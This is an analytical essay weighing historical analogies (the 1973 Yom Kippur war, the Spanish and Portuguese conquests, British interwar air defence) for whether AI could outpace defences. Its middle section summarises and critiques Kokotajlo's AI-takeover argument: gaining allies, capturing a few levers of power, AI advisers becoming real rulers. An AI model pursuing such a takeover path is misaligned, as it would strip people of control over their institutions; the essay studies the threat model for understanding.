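# Historical analogies for judging whether AI could outpace military and institutional defences

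## What the question is, and how analogies are used to answer it

Historians, strategists and AI researchers often turn to past technological surprises when they ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could advance faster than armed forces and public institutions can defend against it. Their cases range from the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires to the use of drones in Ukraine. They argue that because the present resembles a past case in some respects, today's defenders may fare as well or as badly against an unfamiliar capability as earlier ones did. These analogies can be very good or nearly worthless, and judging them requires being clear about the question.

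### When a threat outpaces a defence

A threat outpaces a defence when it changes faster than the defender can notice the change, decide what to do, build a countermeasure and train people to use it. The total delay is roughly the sum of the time these four steps take, though some can overlap. Suppose they take two years together and the threat takes a new form every six months. The countermeasure will then fit a threat four versions old. More effort helps only if it shortens a step or produces a countermeasure that works against several versions at once. A single sudden change can also outpace a defence if it is big enough to defeat the defender within those two years.

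Military defences consist of forces, doctrine (an army's settled way of fighting) and deterrence, which means convincing an opponent that an attack would fail or do them more harm than good. Institutional defences include regulators, the procurement offices that buy equipment, the teams that secure computers, and emergency planners. Armies and institutions tend to be delayed at different steps. A brigade commander can change tactics in an afternoon but cannot get a new type of missile that quickly. A software company can write a fix for a security flaw in a day, but hospitals and town halls may take months to install it.

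Two estimates given to the British Parliament suggest why the question is pressing in late 2026. At the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Future of Warfare* (2026), held in February, Keith Dear, founder of the company Cassi, put China's openly released AI models six to twelve months behind American ones. That gap is a rough measure of how quickly a frontier capability reaches a rival and anyone else who can download the model. Sir Hew Strachan, a historian of war, told the same session that Britain could not deliver seriously on its defence commitments until after 2030, or even 2035, and could do almost nothing in 2026 or 2027. Those estimates would allow between four and eighteen rounds of catching up before the British programme is ready. Both are opinions offered in answer to questions, so the calculation depends on the witnesses' judgement. Strachan also warned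 against being led by new technology, because old trends continue beside new ones and some changes are reversed.

### A worked example: October 1973

In the opening hours of the June 1967 war, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Egyptian air force, mostly on the ground. According to Doran's *Hidden Calculation Behind Yom Kippur War*, control of the air then made Arab tanks easy targets and the Israeli army unstoppable. At two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together, Egypt across the Suez Canal into the Sinai desert and Syria on the Golan Heights.

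Egyptian infantry crossed the canal with large numbers of the Sagger, a wire-guided Soviet anti-tank missile that a soldier steers by joystick to targets up to three kilometres away. Behind them was a dense belt of anti-aircraft guns and missiles, including the mobile SA-6. Israel knew that its enemies had these weapons but had not worked out what effect they would have when used together in large numbers. Egyptian forces fired anti-aircraft missiles at the aircraft that came to help Israel's tanks, and used Saggers against tanks that counter-attacked without air support and with little infantry or artillery.

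The Israeli armoured division that held the Sinai front started with just under 300 tanks, and by the next morning more than half had been destroyed or damaged. Over the whole war, on both fronts, Israel lost roughly 100 aircraft, about 400 tanks beyond repair, and over 2,500 soldiers. Its workshops repaired several hundred more tanks and returned them to service. Histories give different totals. Short-range rockets and enemy tank guns, rather than missiles, knocked out many of the tanks.

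*Technological surprise* is the harm a defender suffers because it did not expect, or did not prepare for, an opponent's capability or the effect of that capability. The opening chapter of *On Flexibility* (Finkel, 2011), a study of how armies recover from technological and doctrinal surprise, borrows a distinction from Efraim Kam. A defender may not know that a weapon exists, as the Americans did not know of the Japanese torpedo used at Pearl Harbor, or it may know of the weapon but misjudge its effect, as happened with Egypt's use of the Sagger.

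*Doctrinal surprise* is the harm a defender suffers because an opponent uses known equipment in an unexpected way. The surprise of October 1973 was also doctrinal, and perhaps mainly so. Murray (2014) argues in *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* that the surprise lay less in the timing of the offensive than in how the Arab armies fought.

Not everyone agrees that weapons or tactics were the main cause of Israel's early losses. For about a decade after the war, most people blamed the intelligence services for failing to warn of the attack; later, many experts blamed poor preparation instead. *Strategic surprise or fundamental flaws?* uses recently released evidence to argue for something closer to the older view, tracing the army's bad initial deployment to the missing warning. Shamir (2023), in *No Surprise*, likewise argues that an early warning would have let Israel deploy enough troops to repel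 the attack. If that is right, 1973 is a weaker example of technology outrunning a defence, because the same army would have coped with two more days' notice. But reserves had reached the Sinai by 8 October, and their counter-attack that day failed too. The missing warning therefore explains much of the first two days' losses, but not the failed counter-attack.

The shock of the 1973 war prompted much of the work in intelligence studies, including that of Michael Handel, a strategist who wrote on both intelligence failure and technological surprise. Military Strategy Magazine describes him as an early leader of the field. According to *On Flexibility*, Handel separated two ways of deceiving an opponent about capability. A state can hide its strength so that others underestimate it, as Israel did before 1967, or exaggerate its strength to deter them, as the Soviet Union did when Americans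 came to fear a "bomber gap". Egypt needed neither with the Sagger missile, because Israel had the facts about it and drew too little from them. In *The Yom Kippur War*, Maia builds on Handel's account of surprise attack to compare the Egyptian and Israeli forces of 1967 with those of 1973. This is a sensible way to study the case, since the change between the wars is what caught Israel out.

### How Israel recovered, and how long it took

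Israeli armour began to adapt within days. A Sagger operator has to guide the missile all the way to the target, which takes around 25 seconds at long range. Tank crews learned to post lookouts for launches, swerve or drop behind a rise, and fire at the operator's probable position. Commanders brought up mortars, artillery and infantry to move with the tanks. On 14 October Egyptian armour advanced beyond its own anti-aircraft cover and lost 200 tanks or more in a day. On the night of the 15th Israeli troops crossed to the Egyptian side of the canal. Ground units then knocked out anti-aircraft missile batteries that the air force had struggled to destroy, which allowed Israeli aircraft to operate over that part of the front again.

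*Adaptation time* is the time from the first appearance of a capability to a counter that works in practice. For massed infantry missiles, it was between one and two weeks if counted from 6 October 1973, when they were first met in battle, but ten years if counted from 1963, when the Soviet army first fielded the Sagger missile. The second figure is several hundred times the first, and nothing about the war itself settles which to use. It is therefore worth checking which starting point was used for any quoted adaptation time, whether for missiles or for AI.

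*Lead time* is how long only one side has a capability. Israel had few comparable missiles in the field until American deliveries arrived late in the war, so Egypt kept its lead for most of the fighting. But the lead had become of little use well before it ended, because Israel found a counter without acquiring the weapon. Lead time therefore overstates an attacker's advantage whenever the defender can adapt by other means. Such adaptation seems to be common. According to an article on disruptive innovation in Military Strategy Magazine, new battlefield weapons often work only for a while because opponents usually find countermeasures quickly.

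A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough for one side to impose its will whatever the other side does. A surprise attack can do serious damage and help the attacker politically without coming close to giving it such a lead, as Egypt's attack on Israel did in 1973. Egypt planned only to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of desert under the protection of its missiles, and when its tanks went further they took heavy losses. The war ended with Israeli troops west of the canal and an Egyptian army cut off. Still, Egypt's early success helped it in the diplomacy that followed, and it regained all of the Sinai by treaty in 1982.

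In *On Flexibility*, Finkel, an Israeli colonel, grades how well armies recover. According to Marcus's (2014) review, an army at the highest grade recovers completely and devises a response of its own. At the next grade it neutralises the damage without hitting back, and at the one below it only reduces the damage. An army that cannot do even this has failed. Finkel examines four recoveries and three failures. He attributes the Israeli success to an informal culture that let commanders on the spot improvise and made up for a lack of variety in their weapons. He counts the Soviet army in Afghanistan, with its rigid doctrine and steep hierarchy, among the failures.

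Finkel concludes that armies rely too much on predicting the next battlefield and should build forces that can recover when the prediction fails. The argument has considerable merit, but he chose his seven cases to show how recovery works, so they can't establish how often it happens. Flexibility also helps only if the defender survives the first attack. Israel had reserves to call up, a wide desert between the canal and its cities, and an ally flying in supplies. Shamir's point about warning concerns surviving the opening attack, while Finkel's about flexibility concerns what comes next, and a government facing AI would presumably want some of each.

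### Surprise in institutions

These terms also fit institutions, though less neatly. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, extend the idea beyond war. They define a technological surprise as strategic when it unexpectedly overturns the assumptions behind a plan, alters a whole field, and so forces a major response. They admit that the label is partly a matter of choice, since policymakers decide what requires a response. Such a surprise also doesn't need an attacker. Asbestos and plastics worked as their makers intended but caused harm elsewhere years later.

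Their recent example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled American policymakers in 2025. They had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, partly because export controls denied it the most advanced chips. Chinese engineers worked around the shortage by tailoring software closely to the chips they had, an old technique that had become less common when computing power was cheap. Most AI researchers were not surprised, because papers, patents and commercial activity had shown the progress as it happened. Officials did not talk often enough to the people following that evidence. DeepSeek is a borderline case of technological surprise, since it is hard to name any harm beyond proving policymakers wrong, but it does show an institution failing to notice progress that was publicly documented.

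Langan Riekhof and Lin find the same weakness in older surprises. American analysts saw the build-up before the Tet Offensive of 1968 in Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. Governments had numerous warnings of a pandemic before COVID-19 but were busy with other things. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept American intelligence agencies and police from sharing what they knew. In each case, the delay came in noticing the threat or deciding to act, well before the stage of choosing what defences to build.

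### How an analogy carries a conclusion

Psychologists describe analogy as mapping the relations in a familiar situation onto a new one, an account that Christie and Gao (2020) take from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. In their example, a child knows that a tower falls when big blocks are placed on small ones, and therefore puts the small stool on the large one to reach the cookie jar. The child applies the same relation between size, position and stability to the stools, even though they look nothing like the blocks.

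In a historical analogy, the past event is the *source case* and the present question is the *target case*. The argument consists of a list of features the two cases share and a causal claim, usually unstated, that these features produced the outcome in the source case and so will produce it in the target case. If none of the shared features caused the outcome, the analogy supports no conclusion, however many features the cases share.

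Israel's preparations for the 1973 war show how an analogy can mislead. Tanks and aircraft had won quickly in 1967, and Israel expected them to do so again against the same enemies on much of the same ground. But the tanks had advanced quickly in 1967 because Israeli aircraft controlled the sky. In 1973, anti-aircraft missiles removed this cause of the earlier success, although most of the similarities between the two wars remained.

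Suppose someone uses the 1973 war as a source case to argue that defenders will suffer early losses to AI and then recover. Besides a general resemblance between the two surprises, the argument needs an AI counterpart to each of the features below, which plausibly caused the Israeli recovery.

| Feature | October 1973 | What would have to hold for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the harm | Crews could see the missiles coming | Defenders can tell that an attack has happened and how it worked |
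| Authority to react | Tank commanders changed tactics on the spot | People close to the damage may act without waiting for permission |
| Surviving the first blow | Reserves, and desert to fall back across | Enough working systems remain to mount a response |
| Stability of the threat | Much the same missiles throughout a war of under three weeks | The threat holds still long enough for a counter to be useful |

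The last row looks the most doubtful. The Sagger missile did not change between 6 and 20 October, whereas AI developers keep releasing new models, and a counter to one may not work against the next. Records from 2025 and 2026 show how far AI systems have already tested computer defences, and they bear on every row. The table alone cannot settle the matter, but it turns a vague likeness into claims that evidence could support or undermine.

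### Tests for an analogy

The best-known advice comes from two Harvard scholars, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They thought American governments tended to jump straight to deciding what to do, based on whatever past event the loudest person in the room remembered. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the procedures they proposed to slow this down. Officials should first separate what they know about the situation from what is unclear and what they presume. When an analogy comes up, they should list its likenesses and differences. May's rule of thumb was that a list with fewer than three of each calls for more discussion. Officials should also ask what new evidence would change a presumption, and put odds on the outcomes they expect. A NASA outline on the use of history contains the same basic checks, so the method has also appeared outside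 foreign policy.

Dear's evidence to Parliament shows how this sorting applies to AI. It is known that Chinese developers release capable models openly. It is unclear how far those models trail the American ones, since any estimate depends on how the gap is measured. Dear presumes that access to a smarter model brings better weapons, tactics and strategies, and hence a significant advantage over an adversary. He may be right, but much of the case for a decisive advantage from AI rests on that step, for which he offered the least evidence.

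Neustadt and May used the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as their model of good practice. President Kennedy's advisers compared an American air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped turn Kennedy against the strike. They also considered the Suez crisis of 1956 and the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, but dropped them as less instructive. The crisis is rather thin evidence for the method, because nobody had written the method down in 1962, the crisis might have ended well for other reasons, and the comparison that mattered most was a moral one about striking without warning. Donato himself says it would be simplistic to credit the outcome to a sophisticated use of history. Still, the method's checks take little effort and seem unlikely to make a decision worse.

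In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American leaders decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and then to send ground troops. He found that they chose analogies by surface likeness and kept using them despite mounting contrary evidence. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, uses Khong's work to examine the Obama administration's habit of comparing Afghanistan with Vietnam. He names two mental shortcuts behind such choices: people pick the past event that looks most like the present one, or the one that comes to mind most easily. The second shortcut fits Mouritzen's *Don't mention the war* (2025), which reports that statesmen in general turn to their own country's last major war and that this is seldom a good idea.

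The analogy that did the most damage in 1965 was Munich, the 1938 conference at which Britain's prime minister gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia. President Johnson wrote in a note to himself, "To give in = another Munich." Senator Mike Mansfield told him repeatedly that Vietnam was not like Munich, but failed to persuade him. Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, argues that such comparisons are powerful because they supply so much at once: a description of the problem, the size of the stakes, a moral verdict, a course of action and its chance of success. The Munich analogy also rests on a claim that nobody can check, that firmness in 1938 would have stopped Hitler. Many analogies for AI rest on a similar claim about what would have happened if the defender had acted sooner.

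Khong goes further and says that historical analogies have generally led policymakers astray. That may be too strong, because scholars of the subject write mostly about disasters and probably overlook the less dramatic occasions when a comparison helped. But leaders are still tempted to use analogies badly, because analogies persuade people. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experimental studies, with 4,444 participants in total, which found that appeals to historical analogy raised the American public's confidence in leaders' foreign policy decisions. A leader can gain that confidence even when the comparison is unsound.

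Knowing a source case thoroughly does not prevent people from repeating its mistakes either. Israel's military intelligence and wider defence establishment spent decades preoccupied with their failure to anticipate the attack that began the 1973 war. Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after that war began. In *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, Gat (2024) judges that all the elements of the earlier surprise had recurred.

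## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests, 1507–1533

Between 1507 and 1533, small Spanish and Portuguese forces seized the capitals of the two largest empires in the Americas and several of the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, brought these campaigns into the debate about AI with *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), which argues that a small group with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a much larger society. Its force sizes come from Wikipedia, and sixteenth-century figures are unreliable, so they give orders of magnitude at best.

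### What the three commanders did

Afonso de Albuquerque attacked towns on the Arabian coast in 1507 and governed Portugal's possessions in Asia from 1509 to 1515. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and fought rulers whose lands were far richer and more populous than Portugal. As the historian Roger Lee de Jesus recounts in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (2021), Albuquerque took Goa, on India's west coast, in 1510 and Melaka, on the strait leading to China, in 1511. He failed to take Aden in 1513 but took Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. He wanted ports from which Portugal could control shipping, and did not try to rule the interior.

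Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000. He controlled most of central Mexico within 300 kilometres of the capital, according to an account from the University of Texas at Austin (2024). One exception was Tlaxcala, an independent state between the capital and the coast. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés and then joined him.

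Cortés entered Tenochtitlan that November as a guest, took Moctezuma hostage and governed through him for some months. In 1520 the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large as Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated it and absorbed the survivors. While he was away, his men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city's people rose against them. The Spaniards tried to slip out of the city on the night of 30 June. Aztec warriors killed half of them and thousands of their allies, according to lecture notes from the University of Warwick. Smallpox then struck the capital and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. In May 1521 Cortés returned with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats for fighting on the lake, and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. The city fell in August.

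Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. The Incas ruled about ten million people along the Andes, and Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huáscar in a civil war. In November, Atahualpa came to meet Pizarro at Cajamarca with several thousand attendants, mostly unarmed. The Spaniards ambushed them and took him prisoner while a much larger Inca army camped nearby. They used his authority for eight months, killed him in July 1533, and entered the capital, Cuzco, that November with the help of Incas who had opposed him. Inca resistance continued until 1572.

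### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was responding to some AI researchers' view that an AI could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. On this view, it would need to start with control of a great power's resources or improve far faster than its rivals. Cortés should have lost if conquerors generally needed that kind of advantage.

Kokotajlo's explanation starts with technology. The Spaniards had steel, horses and gunpowder, which the Aztecs and Incas lacked, and the Portuguese had somewhat better ships, armour and cannon than their enemies. But he doubts that equipment was enough. If Cortés had given all his weapons to 500 local warriors, trained them thoroughly and gone home, Kokotajlo does not think they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

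He therefore adds a second cause, skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts around Africa. Their opponents had never encountered anything like them. He argues that luck or genius might explain one such conquest, but hardly three by men from the same part of Europe within about thirty years. He had never heard of Albuquerque when he began the post, but he predicted from the first two cases that a third would exist and went looking for it.

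The argument implies that an AI system would not need miraculous weapons, and that a modest lead in persuasion, hacking or the software that runs military equipment might be enough. The system could begin with little knowledge of the world, as Cortés did. Several AIs could also succeed while competing with one another, since the conquistadors fought among themselves throughout. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described takeover as a process of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next fight, so the conqueror never has to beat everyone at once.

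He hedged these claims heavily, saying that he was no historian and that one set of cases could not prove anything about AI. When readers objected that he had neglected disease, he added that the lesson might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew that concession after reading three long history books.

Kokotajlo wrote down what he expected to find before he finished reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century account of both American conquests, and later marked his answers in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He concluded that Cortés would have had better than a one-in-ten chance of success without the epidemic, and that horses and steel armour mattered more than guns. Pizarro had questioned Cortés before setting out, whereas the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. Few people who argue from history check themselves like this. But he judged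 his own answers, the questions were loosely worded, and Prescott wrote long before modern work on native sources. Someone could also accept the one-in-ten figure and still believe that disease decided the war.

### Two other lessons from Peru

Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, used the Incas to make a different point in *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018). He asked whether humanity might share their fate, "faced with a Spanish culture incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring to them". He worried that people would stop understanding machines' decisions, which could happen without any conquest. The comparison is historically weak. Kokotajlo notes that the Incas decided fairly early that the Spaniards were ordinary men. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled, besieged Cuzco and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements.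 Atahualpa's mistake was that he did not expect 168 men to kidnap him with his army close by.

A January 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong uses all three conquests in a catalogue of ways that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could go wrong. Its author acknowledges extensive help from AI. The essay concludes from Peru that a small, capable actor needs to capture only a few levers of power, because the society's own chain of command will then work for the captor. Cajamarca supports this fairly well, since Inca commanders went on obeying Atahualpa in captivity. If this is right, a society without a single centre should be harder to conquer. The Maya, for example, had no emperor to seize, and their last independent kingdom survived until 1697. But the author chose these precedents to illustrate a danger, so the length of the catalogue is little evidence of how likely that danger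 is.

### How much disease explains

Matthew Barnett, one of the readers who prompted Kokotajlo's caveat, argued that Old World diseases brought down the Aztec and Inca empires and that weapons and cunning were secondary. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* similarly describes the Aztecs as too devastated to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo replied that if the natives outnumbered the Spaniards 10,000 to one, an epidemic that killed nine-tenths of them would still leave odds of 1,000 to one, so a small force would still have beaten an enormous one. Barnett answered that a society's power does not fall in proportion to its population. If nine people in ten die, the survivors lose their commanders, their harvests and their ability to act together, and perhaps no functioning state remains. Barnett is right about the principle, but a loss of nine-tenths describes the decline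 over the following century or so. Estimates for the first Mexican epidemic commonly run from a quarter to a half, which is closer to the toll of the Black Death in Europe, and most European states survived that.

The order of events is better evidence of smallpox's role than the death rate. In Mexico, Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala and captured Moctezuma before smallpox arrived, so disease did not help him enter the capital. But he lost the city after about seven months, before the epidemic took hold there, and won it back only afterwards. Smallpox also killed many of his allies, including Tlaxcalan leaders, so it is hard to say how far it shifted the balance in the siege.

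In Peru, an epidemic, probably of smallpox, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in the 1520s, and two of his other sons fought a war over the succession. When Pizarro later invaded, the state had survived the epidemic but was still suffering from the war. Kokotajlo replies that civil wars are common, so invaders can often find one. That is fair, but it amounts to accepting the caveat he had withdrawn.

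Disease may have mattered most after the fighting was over. New epidemics kept killing native people, including those who had fought for Cortés, while most Spaniards had some immunity. A former ally who might have challenged Spanish rule in 1530 was less able to do so by 1550. This helps explain why the Spaniards ended up in power, which puzzled Kokotajlo because a local ruler could have used them and then discarded them.

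### Whose war it was

Spaniards made up roughly one per cent of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. Their native allies numbered 80,000 to 200,000 and the defenders 80,000 to 300,000, so the two sides may have been about the same size. The Spaniards and their allies therefore did not face odds of 10,000 to one.

An article from Oxford University Press (2021) calls the small, heroic band of Spaniards a myth of European and Euro-American writers, and warns against a second myth, that the Tlaxcalans betrayed their own people. Tlaxcala was a separate state and an old enemy of the Aztecs, and its leaders had good reason to treat the Spaniards as useful auxiliaries. According to the University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*, these leaders offered their daughters in marriage to seal the alliance. Much of the diplomacy depended on Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom Maya rulers had given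 to Cortés. She interpreted for him in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. Some of what Kokotajlo counts as Spanish cunning was therefore hers or that of local rulers pursuing their own plans.

The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), names native disunity, disease and steel weapons as the main causes of the conquest, and thinks the expeditions would probably have failed if any one had been missing. He also disputes that the conquest was complete by 1521 or 1533, because the Spaniards at first governed through local elites and took generations to control much of the territory. Kokotajlo answers this second point well by arguing that the important moment is when the defenders lose their last realistic chance to expel the invader, even if the worst effects come decades later.

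The size of the technological gap is harder to settle and matters more. Kokotajlo's argument requires a modest gap, and he points out that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour and that Cortés's force came close to destruction several times. De Jesus quotes the military historian John Guilmartin's view that the Spaniards could probably have beaten the Incas without gunpowder. This doesn't show that the gap was small, because Guilmartin put great weight on steel, horses and disciplined formations, which the Incas also lacked. In *Burying the White Gods*, an essay reposted by Hall of Maat, the historian Camilla Townsend complains that sympathetic scholars often avoid admitting how superior the Europeans' means of conquest were. If Townsend is right, the conquests illustrate technological surprise better than Kokotajlo allows, but they tell us less about an AI that is only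 slightly ahead.

Native armies adapted. The Aztecs learned to cope with cannon and cavalry, mostly from battles they lost, though Kokotajlo found that they never quite mastered long pikes against horses. Manco Inca defeated the relief columns less than four years after Cajamarca, but by then the Spaniards had allies and reinforcements, and he could not retake Cuzco. Native armies adapted quickly by sixteenth-century standards, but they still took longer than the Spaniards needed to win allies.

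### The Portuguese exception

Kokotajlo's best answer to the objection that disease explains the conquests is the case of Albuquerque, who won without an epidemic and against opponents who had gunpowder and sometimes more cannon than he did. Barnett replied that Albuquerque took trading ports, whereas Cortés and Pizarro brought down civilisations. Kokotajlo countered that Melaka was a state, with more people and soldiers than its attacker. He is right about Melaka, but his reply does not cover the large land empires of Asia, which the Portuguese rarely challenged away from the coast.

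De Jesus finds that Portuguese superiority was mostly naval and did not last. Portuguese ships could fire heavy guns in broadsides, and few Asian states had a comparable navy. The advantage faded quickly on land. At Aden, Albuquerque's commanders lost control of the assault. In 1547 a later governor, facing the Sultan of Gujarat, broke off his pursuit and hurried back to the boats for fear of being cut off. De Jesus considers a comparison with the Spanish conquests to be "of little value" because the two environments had so little in common.

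He also shows how chroniclers inflated the odds. Some claimed that about 100 Portuguese defended the Indian port of Cochin in 1504 against 80,000 men, or 800 to one. A more critical count gives some 130 Portuguese and Cochin's small army against at most 5,000 men, which is under 40 to one even without counting the local troops.

Asian states soon caught up in gunnery. The Chinese copied captured Portuguese guns and used them to defeat a Portuguese fleet in 1522. In 1546 an official counted more than 130 smuggled Portuguese cannon in the kingdoms around Cochin. Portugal's lead therefore lasted perhaps two decades against its better-organised opponents, and less against China. In that time it gained a network of ports but no mainland empire.

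The political scientist J. C. Sharman makes the broadest case against technological explanations. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. He attributes their expansion to disease in the Americas, deference to strong Asian and African states, and a supremacy at sea that they won by default because land-based rulers cared little about it. In an earlier article, *Myths of military revolution* (2018), he also cites their ability to find local allies. His claim about land-based rulers may be too simple, since de Jesus cites recent work showing that some sultans welcomed merchants and took a close interest in trade.

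Sharman also describes failures that Kokotajlo's three cases leave out. The Asian Review of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak* mentions North Africa, where Portugal and the Habsburgs spent far more men and money and gained little. Asked in 2020, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered the Americas and died of starvation or something similar. A selection effect is therefore likely, but it hardly explains away the fall of the two largest empires on the continent.

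### Technology or division?

These objections do not refute Kokotajlo's claim that a conqueror need not be stronger than everyone else combined. None of the three commanders began with a decisive advantage, and nobody in 1519 would have judged 500 Spaniards stronger than the Aztec empire. The objections do weaken his stronger claim, that a modest edge in technology and skill is enough. Both American empires had an epidemic and a deep political split, and the Spanish advantage in weapons may not have been modest. In Asia, the Portuguese had little advantage in weapons on land and made only small gains there.

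Portuguese technology outpaced defences at sea in the Indian Ocean for a time. In Mexico and Peru, technology mattered less directly. Steel and horses kept a few hundred Spaniards alive long enough to negotiate and made them worth having as allies. Tlaxcala's army might well have destroyed Cortés in September 1519, but its leaders chose to use him instead. Division was therefore probably the larger cause. The Aztecs fell because neighbours and subjects who hated them wanted help against them. Simply having many governments does not explain defeat, since the Maya had many and held out longest.

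For AI, this shifts attention from the size of the capability gap to who would want to make a deal with an AI system. The closest counterpart to Tlaxcala would be a government or company that feared its human rivals more than its AI system, gave the system real power to beat them, and expected to remain in charge. In return for their help, the Tlaxcalans received privileges from the Spanish crown that most other native peoples never had, but they lived under Spanish rule for the next three hundred years.

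## The bomber and British air defence, 1932–1945

In the 1930s most informed people in Britain believed that bombers had outpaced any possible defence and that the next war would begin with the ruin of London. They were largely wrong, for two separate reasons. Engineers and airmen built a defence that worked by day, and the bombing itself was much less deadly than the experts had calculated. The case is therefore a useful check on pessimistic analogies such as the Spanish conquests.

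### Why Baldwin's claim was reasonable

On 10 November 1932, during a debate on disarmament, Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". The history blog Airminded points out that Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, was then Lord President of the Council, a cabinet post with few duties. *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2008), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, ranks the speech among the most misunderstood famous speeches. Baldwin wanted governments to abolish their air forces if they could also find a way to control civil aircraft.

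In *A Fear for the Future*, Baldwin (1932) based his claim that the bomber would always get through on the size of the sky. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so each sector over a large town would contain between ten and several hundred cubic miles of air. Fighters would have to find a few aircraft in that space, perhaps in cloud. He concluded that the only defence was to kill more women and children, more quickly, than the enemy did.

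Faster bombers left defenders less time to respond. In the First World War, observers on the coast could report slow bombers early enough for fighters to climb and meet them. *The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026) cites an official estimate from November 1934 that fighters needed sixteen minutes' warning of aircraft approaching at 250 miles per hour. Such a bomber would cover nearly 70 miles in that time. Britain's concrete sound mirrors on the Kent coast could pick up engines at perhaps 20 miles on a good day, which gave less than five minutes' warning.

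The alternative was a standing patrol, with fighters always in the air near every likely target. This would have taken more fighters than the Royal Air Force (RAF) could afford, because some would always be on the ground refuelling or under repair, and the patrols would have to cover many places while an attacker could send all its bombers to one. In the RAF's 1934 exercise, fighters intercepted only two in every five attacking aircraft.

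Baldwin's reasoning was therefore sound for a defender who had to search by eye and ear. His mistake was to assume that the limits of detection in 1932 were permanent. Hardly anyone in politics disputed his claim, but they disagreed about how to respond. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) describes a later debate in which he took the claim as proof that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while the Labour opposition took it as proof that such armaments were futile.

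### The casualty forecasts

Officials forecast casualties by multiplying the tons of bombs an enemy might drop by the casualties expected per ton. Titmuss (1950), in *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the official history of wartime social policy, traces the casualty rate to the eighteen German aeroplane raids on London in 1917–18. The sixteen night raids had caused 52 casualties per ton, and the two day raids 121. The average for the whole country over the whole of the First World War was only 16. For crowded cities, the Air Staff settled on 50 casualties per ton and assumed that a third of them would be deaths.

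A couple of morning raids caused a large share of Britain's air-raid casualties in the First World War. According to the UK government's *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), the day raid of 13 June 1917 killed 162 people and injured 432. That was about an eighth of the total.

The Air Staff expected heavier bombing each time it made a new estimate. The worst raid on London in the First World War had dropped three tons of bombs. In 1924 the Air Staff expected 100 tons on the first day of a new war. By 1937 planners expected 644 tons a day, with as many as 3,500 tons in the first twenty-four hours.

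*The Expected Consequences*, the next chapter of Titmuss's history, gives the estimates that came from multiplying bomb tonnage by casualties per ton. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's planning body for war, assumed 600,000 killed and 1,200,000 injured in sixty days, which at 50 casualties per ton implies 600 tons of bombs a day. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, and in April 1939 it sent local authorities a million burial forms. A group of eminent psychiatrists expected three mental casualties for every physical one. By 1937 most senior civil officials no longer knew where the figure of 50 had come from. It was revised only once, to 72, after reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona in March 1938.

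*Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter, gives the outcome.

| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Close to 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton | 50, later 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities in 1940–41 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Civilians injured | 1,200,000 in sixty days | About 235,000 in the whole war, 86,000 of them seriously |

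Most of the error in estimated casualties per ton was there from the start, because officials had relied uncritically on evidence from a few old raids and done little research on what high explosive does to a city. Shelters and evacuation explain some of the error. The German switch to night raids, when fewer people were in the streets, also contributed, though Titmuss thinks only a little. Radar and fighters cannot explain it, because the rate counts only bombs that fell. Officials had also overrated the German air force, which did not attempt a knock-out blow in September 1939.

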